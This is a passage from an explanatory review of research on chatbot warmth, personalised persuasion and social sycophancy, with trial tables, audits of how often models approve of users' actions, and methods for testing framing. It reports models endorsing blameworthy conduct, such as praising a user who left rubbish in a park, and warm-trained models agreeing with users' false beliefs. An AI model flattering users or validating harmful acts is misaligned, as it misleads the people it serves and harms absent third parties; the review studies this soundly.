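Participants noticed both manipulations. On 7-point scales, they rated the warm assistants 5.4 for warmth and the others 4.5. They rated the assistants that mentioned participants' backgrounds 5.6 for using that information and the others 3.9. But the "neutral" assistants scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the trial compared a warm manner with a mildly warm one. Mentioning participants' backgrounds also raised the neutral assistant's warmth rating from 4.2 to 4.7.

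The results for the four groups are below. A larger fall in confidence means the assistant was more persuasive, and a higher reading-ease score means simpler text.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts, out of 100 | Initial approvers who switched to rejection | Words per answer | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) | 98 | 26 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) | 98 | 34 |
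| Background references | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) | 119 | 40 |
| Both | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) | 119 | 44 |

Warmth alone and background references alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. But when the assistant already used background references, adding warmth made it more persuasive, and confidence fell by 8.2 points instead of 4.4. Researchers call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one property depends on another. Its size is the difference between the effect of warmth with background references and the effect without them: 3.8 − (−7.5) = 11.3 points.

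Averaged over both situations, warmth reduced persuasion by about 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A tester who looked only at that average might have concluded that warmth does not matter. The interaction also makes it risky to apply a result from a chatbot without memory to one that mentions the user's job in every answer.

After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the assistant with both additions was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.2 points less to 3.0 points more. It did not differ significantly from the plain assistant or from those with one addition. On average, the combination seems to have restored most of the lost persuasion, but how much is very uncertain. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant and seem out of place from a neutral one, but they did not test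 this explanation.

The task was fictional and had no right answer, so the trial cannot show which manner led to better decisions. Participants also had nothing to lose, which may have made them easier to sway than someone deciding about their own mortgage. "Warmth" in this trial meant praise and emojis, and a chatbot that showed warmth by taking someone's worries seriously might have a different effect.

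### Length and readability

The table also shows a *confound*, a second difference between the versions that could produce the result by itself. Background references lengthened each answer by about 21 words. People may have disliked the personal references, or the extra words may have diluted the argument, since an analogy with someone's hobby adds no evidence about floods. Warmth didn't change the length, but both warmth and the references made the answers easier to read.

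Yazan and colleagues tried to account for this by adding length and readability to their statistical model. The effect of references alone was no longer significant once they included either one, and neither was the effect of warmth alone once they included readability. This does not show that length or readability was responsible, because the references caused the extra words, and controlling for length may therefore remove part of the references' own effect. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same dilemma in text experiments generally, where detailed controls can erase the difference under study and crude ones leave confounds in place.

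Length is a less plausible explanation for the interaction, because the references added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without reducing persuasion. The interaction was also almost unchanged after statistical adjustment for length and readability.

It is better to control for length before the trial. A tester could give another group analogies of the same length that are unrelated to their background, which would separate the effect of the personal reference from that of the extra words. Padding the plain answers with 21 words of filler might dilute them too.

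### Missed effects and sample size

Yazan and colleagues detected no effect on decisions, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Each group had only about 70 initial approvers, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 19 percentage points fewer switches with the warm assistant than with the plain one to 13 points more. To claim that warmth makes no practical difference, a tester should decide in advance what difference would matter, say 5 points either way, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits.

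A tester can work out beforehand how many people a trial needs. Suppose 50% of users agree with a plain chatbot, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with a warm one, at the usual 5% significance level. For that, the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate. The number of people in each group is then

n = 2.8² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

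or 770 in total. The difference is squared, so a tester looking for a rise of 5 points would need about four times as many people.

Estimating an interaction takes a much larger trial than estimating an average effect, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. To estimate the average effect of warmth, a tester compares one half of the participants with the other half. To estimate how warmth interacts with background references, the tester splits each half again and subtracts one difference from another. Each of the four averages now rests on a quarter of the participants, and the errors in all four add up, which doubles the standard error. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the tester needs four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

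If warmth raised agreement from 50% to 60% without background references and had no effect with them, the interaction would be 10 points. Detecting it would take about 775 people in each of four groups, or 3,100 in total, compared with 770 for an average effect of 10 points. The factor of 16 in Gelman's title applies when the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which he considers a reasonable default. If references reduced the effect of warmth from 10 points to 3 instead of removing it, the total would rise to about 6,300.

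As a shortcut, testers sometimes conclude that warmth affects two groups differently because its effect is significant in one and not in the other. This is a mistake, because the second effect might be nearly as large as the first and have just missed significance. The tester has to test the difference between the two effects directly. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, names this mistake as one reason why so many small studies report interactions.

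Yazan and colleagues tested the interaction directly, and an interaction that reverses an effect is easier to detect than one that only weakens it. Even so, they calculated that their trial had 80% power only for interactions of about 13 points or more, and for effects of a single property of about 9.5 points or more. The effects they found were smaller than these thresholds. In trials with low power, an estimate usually reaches significance only if chance has exaggerated it, so a repeat of this trial would probably find smaller effects.

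## Framing: how the chatbot presents the user's situation and options

A chatbot's framing can affect a user's judgement in two ways. First, the chatbot may judge what the user has done. Suppose the would-be owner of the bike shop has snapped at their partner for worrying about the mortgage. A chatbot can describe this as standing up for a dream or as brushing aside a fair concern. Approving of the user's conduct can harm someone outside the conversation, such as the partner, who gets no chance to give their own account. Second, the chatbot selects the reasons the user sees for and against a choice, for example by leading with the pension and never mentioning the boredom. This mainly affects which option the user picks.

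### How often chatbots approve of what users did

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Their measure is the *endorsement rate*. Each model answers a set of personal questions. GPT-4o then acts as a *model judge*, a language model that scores replies by a written rubric, and sorts each answer into one of four groups: explicit approval of the user's action, explicit disapproval, implicit approval (such as helping with the plan without comment) and neutral. The researchers drop the implicit and neutral answers and divide the approvals by the approvals and disapprovals together. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the counts in a preprint with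 the same title. These are the ones for 3,027 requests for advice:

| Source of the answers | Explicit approval | Explicit disapproval | Implicit or neutral | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 369 | 574 | 2,046 | 369 ÷ 943 = 39% |
| GPT-4o | 577 | 55 | 2,349 | 577 ÷ 632 = 91% |

The 11 models averaged 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it. The "49% more often" figure is also a difference in percentage points.

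The researchers dropped the implicit and neutral answers because their annotators could not reliably tell them apart. Two annotators agreed on only 49% of answers when using four labels, but on 84% when they only had to separate explicit approval from explicit disapproval. The exclusions removed 57% to 86% of answers, depending on the model, and this changes the impression the figures give. When all answers are counted, GPT-4o explicitly approved only modestly more often than people did (19% against 12%). The main difference on these questions is in explicit disapproval, which GPT-4o gave in 2% of its answers and people in 19% of theirs.

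The audit had two other parts. One used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. The other part used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these actions on average, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This part had no human responses for comparison.

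### Are Reddit verdicts a fair standard?

The human answers to the advice questions also came almost entirely from Reddit; professional columnists wrote only 39. For most of the rest, the researchers used the most upvoted comment. Reddit users may prefer a sharp put-down to a careful reply, so these answers could be more critical than a friend's or counsellor's. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may reflect the norms of a particular population, but they got similar results with judgements from online crowdworkers.

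Another problem with the forum posts is that the researchers kept only those whose authors the community had blamed. The human approval rate is therefore 0% by design, and any disagreement with Reddit counts as excess approval. A model with no bias towards users would still score 20% if it disagreed with a fifth of Reddit's verdicts, at the same rate whether they blamed or cleared the poster. To tell bias from ordinary disagreement, a tester also needs posts whose authors the community cleared.

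However, some answers are hard to defend by any standard. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o said the user was not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable". The audit is good evidence that these models criticised users much less than people online do, but weaker evidence that they judged half the conflicts wrongly, because nobody outside those conflicts knows what happened.

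*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train a model to match the human endorsement rate. Doing so would not prove good judgement either, because a model could match a human rate of 39% and still approve of the wrong actions.

### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In one conflict, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had blamed the person who posted in all four cases, while GPT-4o's replies had cleared them. Participants read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human, and the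 second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed source changed how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list or going to an ex's art show without telling their partner. The system prompt told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both versions asked for the same polite, empathic tone, so only the framing was meant to differ.

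This table gives the difference between approval and criticism, in points on scales of 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust):

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
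| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. For the live chat, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so the effect could be quite small or fairly large. The effects were smaller in the live chat, plausibly because people know much more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. In letters they wrote to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

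No group received a neutral reply, so these differences may have arisen because the approving chatbot made people surer of themselves or because the critical one made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users about as often as the approving chatbot did, which makes the approving version fairly realistic. The critical version was more artificial because it blamed people whatever they had done.

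It is also unclear whether approval made judgement worse in the live chat. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a reasonable case. Some participants who felt more in the right may have been right, and some whom the critical chatbot persuaded to apologise may not have needed to. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers could at least compare participants' judgements with a verdict from Reddit.

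The approving chatbot raised the other person's possible point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical one did. This finding was exploratory, but it may help explain why users were less willing to repair the relationship, since people have less reason to make amends when they don't hear why the other person was upset.

*Science* also published a response to the study, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which slightly overstates the findings by describing them as establishing a causal link between alignment strategies and human behaviour. The live experiment varied a system prompt, not a model's training, and apart from the letters, the outcomes were ratings and stated intentions. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet, though the paper on pluralistic preference optimisation cites related work by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which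 social sycophancy made people's real-world interactions seem worse to them over time.

### Arguments that refer to the user's life

The stock-ranking trial by Rahman and colleagues tested how selecting and emphasising reasons affects a choice. The participants were 240 US adults who had invested in shares. They ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had picked companies with comparable prospects, and gave every participant one argument for and one against each.

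For half of the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to at least one fact about their life, such as their job, income, age or household. It also referred to their values, with phrases like "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". For the other half, it made the case without these references. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument followed the same rules in both groups. A model judge that read all the transcripts found that the chatbot covered about the same evidence in each group.

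With the personal arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, a difference of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 36). To check whether people had moved towards the chatbot's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each stock was from its position in that ranking. For example, if a user starts with B, A, C and the chatbot argues for A, B, C, two stocks are one place off, so the distance is 2. If the user then adopts the chatbot's ranking, they have moved 2 points towards it. A user who starts as far away as possible can move up to 4 points. On average, participants moved 1.48 points towards the chatbot's ranking with personal arguments and 0.98 without.

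Participants noticed the influence, rating it 5.20 out of 7 with personal arguments and 4.46 without. But the researchers detected no change in seven other ratings: the quality of the replies, whether the chatbot's ranking was right, its intelligence, its likeability, trust in its ability, trust in its morals and willingness to use it again. For most of these, the data were consistent only with small effects.

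The personal arguments changed the order in which participants ranked the stocks but not, on average, how strongly they wanted to buy them. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The gap between the chatbot's first and last choices widened in the chatbot's favour by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without. Participants had no money at stake.

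Personal facts can be good reasons for a choice, as someone close to retirement should probably care more about risk than someone aged 25. But because the researchers had rotated the recommendation, the chatbot could use the same person's age and income to argue for any of the six possible orders. Citing these facts made the recommendation more persuasive but no more likely to suit the person. Users can check for this by asking the chatbot to argue for the opposite choice using the same facts. If that argument sounds just as convincing, the facts are not enough to decide between the choices.

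The trial also varied whether the chatbot matched its style to the participant's personality, such as by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. With matching, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and matching did not move people closer to the chatbot's ranking. Participants noticed the style matching much less than the personal arguments, so a more noticeable match might have had a clearer effect. Style matching raised the relevant rating from 4.7 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale, while the personal arguments raised theirs from 3.4 to 5.6.

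These results differ from those of the flood-budget trial, where references to people's backgrounds made a neutral assistant less persuasive. Relevance may explain the difference, since a person's income has some bearing on which shares to buy but their hobby has none on flood risk. Neither trial tested this, and Rahman and colleagues combined so many personal details that their results cannot show which ones mattered.

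### Swapping one thing at a time

A tester who doubts Reddit's verdicts can test the chatbot without using them. The basic method is to describe a dispute to the chatbot as one of the parties, describe it in a new conversation as the other party, and check whether the chatbot's verdict depends on who describes the dispute.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models from 2026 on 1,000 pairs of stories, each pair telling both sides of a conflict. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother then gives her side. The models could answer only that the user was or was not at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of pairs through the API, but in 43.0% in DeepSeek's own app. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties more often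 in the app than through the API, by 24.2 percentage points.

Klem and Peters also used 1,000 posts whose authors Reddit users had blamed, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply accepted the user's description of the situation. ChatGPT's replies accepted it 29.9 points more often in the app. A model's framing can therefore look very different depending on whether researchers test it in the app.

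A model can clear both parties without being inconsistent, since perhaps neither the mother nor the teenager did anything terrible. Each version of the story also leaves out some of what the other contains, so it can be reasonable to judge the two versions differently. A model that is lenient with everyone would score badly on this test even if it had no bias towards users.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used a stricter version. They wrote both sides of 60 disputes over dirty dishes, loans, inheritances and similar matters, and always showed the model both accounts in full. They changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first, making 240 prompts. The model had to side with one party, so it contradicted itself if it supported the user both before and after the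 labels were swapped.

Both models favoured the user on average. The researchers measured this bias in log-odds, where a shift of 3 takes a model from undecided to 95% sure. Changing which party in the dispute was "me" shifted the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 16.1 and GPT-4.1 by 9.3. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user on average. A tester who counted only verdicts in the user's favour might have wrongly concluded that the instruction had removed the bias.

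A chatbot might side with the person telling the story for reasons other than deference to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also move their answers towards positions that the prompt attributes to other sources, especially reliable ones. A tester can check for this by adding a version in which neither party is the user. Christian and Mazor did something similar by replacing "my side" and "their side" with "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

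The same approach works for other aspects of framing. For the bike shop, with invented figures, a tester could make these swaps:

| What to swap | Example | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | "My side" and "their side" change places | Both accounts, word for word |
| Gain and loss wording | "7 in 10 such shops survive the first year" or "3 in 10 close within the first year" | The odds and the options |
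| Order of the options | "Should I quit or stay?" or "Should I stay or quit?" | Everything else in the question |
| The user's attitude | A plain account, or the same one with "I know I'm right" or "I feel awful" | The facts of the case |

The last row follows a suggestion in *SyPS* (2026), which found that models respond to signs of confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A test with one neutral prompt may therefore underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is with real users.

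The tester runs each version in a new conversation and counts how often the verdict or recommendation changes. Some changes will be due to chance, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. When Klem and Peters repeated their tests three times in the apps, about 9% of pairs did not get the same classification each time. It is therefore worth repeating some prompts unchanged and comparing how often the answer changes between repeats with how often it changes between versions.

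The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a chatbot sides with the user in both versions of 30 disputes out of 100, against the user in both versions of 10, and with the same party in both versions of the other 60. Its net bias towards users is 20 disputes, but it is inconsistent in 40. Both figures are worth reporting, because unfairly favouring one user doesn't make up for treating another unfairly.

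There is much less evidence about the other swaps than about changing sides. Christian and Mazor varied the order of the two accounts but averaged the results, so their study doesn't show how much order matters. Tests of gain and loss wording in personal advice seem to be even rarer.

Counting verdicts also misses some framing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model can adopt a user's perspective without agreeing with them, for example by describing a news article from the user's political standpoint. A chatbot might tell both the mother and the teenager that they were at fault, yet call the evening "a much-needed break" to one and "being left without dinner" to the other. Detecting this requires comparing the descriptions as well as the verdicts.

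All of these swaps test the chatbot. Finding out whether a framing affects people still takes a randomised trial with users.

### Acknowledging feelings without approving of conduct

Klem and Peters count validating the user's feelings as a form of social sycophancy, though they accept that it can also be appropriate empathy. In one of their examples, a man is uneasy about how close his wife has become to a male colleague, and DeepSeek tells him that it is natural to feel a bit jealous. That seems reasonable, and it does not imply that his wife has done anything wrong.

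In another example, someone dislikes that their best friend spends time with their ex. DeepSeek replied that friendships have an unspoken code, that the friend was breaking it, and that it was normal to feel betrayed. The reply also sounds sympathetic, but in it DeepSeek judged the friend without hearing her side. A rough test for telling sympathy from judgement is whether the absent person could accept the sentence. The friend could probably accept "this hurt you" but not "she betrayed you".

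Acknowledging the user's feelings without approving of their conduct is probably the better reply when the user may have hurt someone, the chatbot has heard only one side, and there is still time to put things right. To the man who announced the pregnancy, a chatbot could say: "You were happy and wanted to share it. Your sister-in-law lost a pregnancy three weeks ago, and hearing this at Christmas may have been very painful. Have you spoken to her since?" This reply recognises his happiness and includes the other person's point of view, which the approving chatbot usually left out.

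Sometimes the user needs a verdict, and a reply that only acknowledges their feelings would avoid the question. A person who asks whether they provoked their partner's violence should hear clearly that the violence was not their fault. Someone who plans to forge a signature and asks if that is all right should hear that it is not, however stressed they are.

Saying nothing about the user's conduct also carries a risk. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, so a chatbot that says only "I can see why you were upset" may leave the user feeling vindicated. It may need to add that it has heard only one side, or that understandable anger does not settle who was right.

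None of the three experiments tested this kind of reply. A useful trial would give one group approval and another criticism. For a third group, the chatbot would acknowledge their feelings and describe the other person's likely point of view. The trial should measure whether people felt understood and whether they later contacted the other person.

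## Tone: warmth, friendliness and bluntness

A warm tone could lead someone to a worse decision in two ways. Developers who make a model warmer may also change its advice, so that it agrees with a user who says their new bike shop can't fail. Or the advice may stay the same, but people may accept it too easily because it sounds kind.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies with more empathy, informality and validation while keeping the meaning and facts. After two passes of training on the rewritten replies, the models' own replies were warmer, according to both human raters and an automatic score.

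The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The gap changed when the user's message contained more than the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
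|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees. Users' anger, happiness or closeness to the model did not detectably change the gap between the two models.

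The paper's abstract gives a larger increase in errors, of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range seems to describe particular combinations of model, task and message, since the average increase for plain questions is well below it. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with per cent. An error rate that rises from 10% to 17% has gone up by 7 percentage points, or 70 per cent in relative terms. The average relative rise across the four tasks was 60 per cent, largely because the original models made few errors on some of them.

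Standard tests would not have revealed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

To check whether any retraining on these conversations would have caused errors, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the kind of message. This makes warmth a likelier cause of the errors than retraining in general, although the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways too.

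"Warmth" here included validation as well as friendliness, so the models may have learned from the rewritten replies to tell people they were right. A chatbot that was friendly without being validating might make fewer of these errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining, though Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

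Ibrahim and colleagues see the same trade-off in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But the update is weak evidence about tone because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the reward signals.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, doubt that it was. They made a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had not, by retraining models on the original ChatGPT replies as well as on warm rewrites of them. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Averaging their results over the three models gives these losses on three sets of questions that both teams used:

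| Questions | Accuracy lost with the original replies, in points | Accuracy lost with the warm replies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Retraining did about as much damage without the warm tone as with it. Shi and colleagues think this is because long, casual chats prepare a model poorly for short factual questions, so training on such chats makes it worse at those questions whatever its tone.

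Both teams could be right about their own models. Retraining of any kind may degrade small models more. In the earlier study, the only model to lose general knowledge was also the smallest, while the cold versions, which came from larger models, mostly maintained their performance. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to lose existing knowledge.

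The newer study also provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. Before retraining, its three models already gave the sycophantic answer in 94% to 96% of the test cases, so warmth could hardly have raised the rate. To settle the dispute, someone would need to retrain a large current model on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then test it with users who are mistaken.

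Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the subject. They trained models to be direct about mathematics and law, firm with users who pressed a mistaken view, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. All three models did better with this mixture than with warmth on every subject when tested on whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure (for Llama, 42% against 27%). But Llama scored 50% without the tone training, and the mixture cut its score on a programming test from 43% to 32%. All three models still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

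A rule based on topic is crude, because a person asking about a lump may be frightened as well as curious. When the researchers added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

### Newer models: sycophancy and coldness

The best evidence on current models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model played a user who sent five messages and either pushed for a convenient answer or had a difficulty that deserved acknowledgement. A model judge gave each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for what might be called coldness (ignoring or distorting what the user had shared, or overriding the user's choices).

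In one example, a team lead is drafting a complaint about a colleague who missed a deadline, and believes the delay was deliberate. A chatbot can acknowledge that the delay sounds frustrating and also say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It would be sycophantic if it agreed that the colleague meant to miss the deadline, and cold if it corrected the complaint without mentioning the frustration.

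With a basic prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it, though about two-thirds of these failures were mild. Seven of the eight models were cold in no more than 5.5% of the conversations designed to test for coldness. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was cold in 26% of them and was also the least sycophantic model.

The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and, on four of the models, another that asked for accuracy together with proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of them:

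| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt and might not notice that the chatbot had stopped responding to people's distress. The combined prompt avoids this but leaves more sycophancy. It may also do less well elsewhere, because Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand to score well on their own rubric. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but no real users took part. The study shows that current models can be much less sycophantic without being cold, but not what would happen if someone trained them to be warmer, as Ibrahim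 and colleagues did with older models.

Neutral questions are also a poor way to check a newer model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four manners through its system prompt. On ordinary exam questions, it got 53% to 54% right with all four. Then a simulated user repeatedly argued against its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its final accuracy was 82% when the prompt asked for independent judgement, 60% with no instructions about manner, 45% when the prompt made it gently agreeable and 9% when it made it strongly agreeable.

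### What users do with the same answer

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same in their factual-question trial by generating neutral answers first and having the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The wrong answers were plausible. One was that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

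This is how warmth affected participants' agreement with the chatbot:

| Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth in log-odds | p-value | Odds of agreeing, warm compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | .030 | 2.1 times |
| Right | 0.66 | .057 | 1.9 times |
| All | 0.47 | .077 | 1.6 times |

The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, and the last column is the exponential of the log-odds. If someone would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer 40% of the time, an effect of 0.72 means they would accept the warm chatbot's wrong answer about 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 72%.

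Warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed significance for right ones. The two estimates differ by 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5, so there is no reason in these data to think that warmth works only on errors. A simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat readier to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. That would also fit the lack of any detectable effect on overall accuracy, since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

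Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers elsewhere. That seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of them counted it as a reason against trusting the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing. That may be true, but people would also seldom mention a cue that had little influence on them.

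The trial also can't show which part of the chatbot's manner mattered, because the warm version combined praise, emojis and an invitation to continue. Warmth doesn't always make a chatbot more influential. In the flood-budget trial, the plain assistant persuaded people most.

### Measuring tone

Participants in the factual-question trial rated the warmth of the warm chatbot at 5.66 out of 7 and that of the neutral one at 4.78. As in the flood-budget trial, the neutral version scored above the midpoint of 4, so the results may not apply to a blunt chatbot. A tester who wants to learn about bluntness needs to write a blunt version and check that people rate it well below the midpoint.

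It helps to check how people perceive a chatbot's tone before the main trial, using different participants. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a sample dialogue with either a polite or a snarky chatbot and rated the chatbot's personality.

A tester can count the emojis, exclamation marks, compliments, apologies and expressions of sympathy in the text, or score it automatically. Ibrahim and colleagues used a score called SocioT Warmth. GPT-2, an older language model, estimates how likely the text is to follow openings such as "My friend said" compared with openings such as "The stranger said", and the score is higher when the text fits the friendly openings better.

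A score like SocioT Warmth can miss what readers care about. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, then compared the replies in pairs. SocioT Warmth agreed with people about which reply ranked higher only 31% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, agreed with them 78% of the time. Warmth and empathy differ, since a chatty reply can ignore the person's problem, and Ibrahim and colleagues had human ratings to support their claim that the retrained models were warmer. Still, a tester shouldn't rely on this score alone.

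Shi and colleagues also found that people used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. Asking raters to compare replies side by side is therefore likely to give more consistent results than asking them to score each one out of seven.

### The case for warmth

People might tell a warm chatbot more about their situation, feel better after talking to it, or stick with a difficult task for longer. These would be benefits for someone using a coaching or companion chatbot. Telling the chatbot more could also lead to better advice, because an adviser can only take account of what a person is willing to say.

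The evidence for these effects is thin. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 282 users of a travel-planning service to a chatbot with an enthusiastic tone, a neutral tone or no instructions about tone. In this field experiment, users of the enthusiastic version wrote messages about 11 words longer than the others did, but didn't send more of them. The longer messages could mean that people disclosed more about themselves, but the extra words may just have been travel details, such as which hotels they wanted.

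Users were about as likely to subscribe with an enthusiastic chatbot (15%) as with a neutral one (14%), while 5% subscribed when the chatbot had no tone instructions. It's hard to see why this last group would differ from both of the others, and with only 33 subscribers in total, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

Jirpongopas and colleagues also cite experiments with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that users trusted a travel chatbot more, and were more satisfied, when it expressed concern for them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, emoticons made human service staff seem warmer but less competent.

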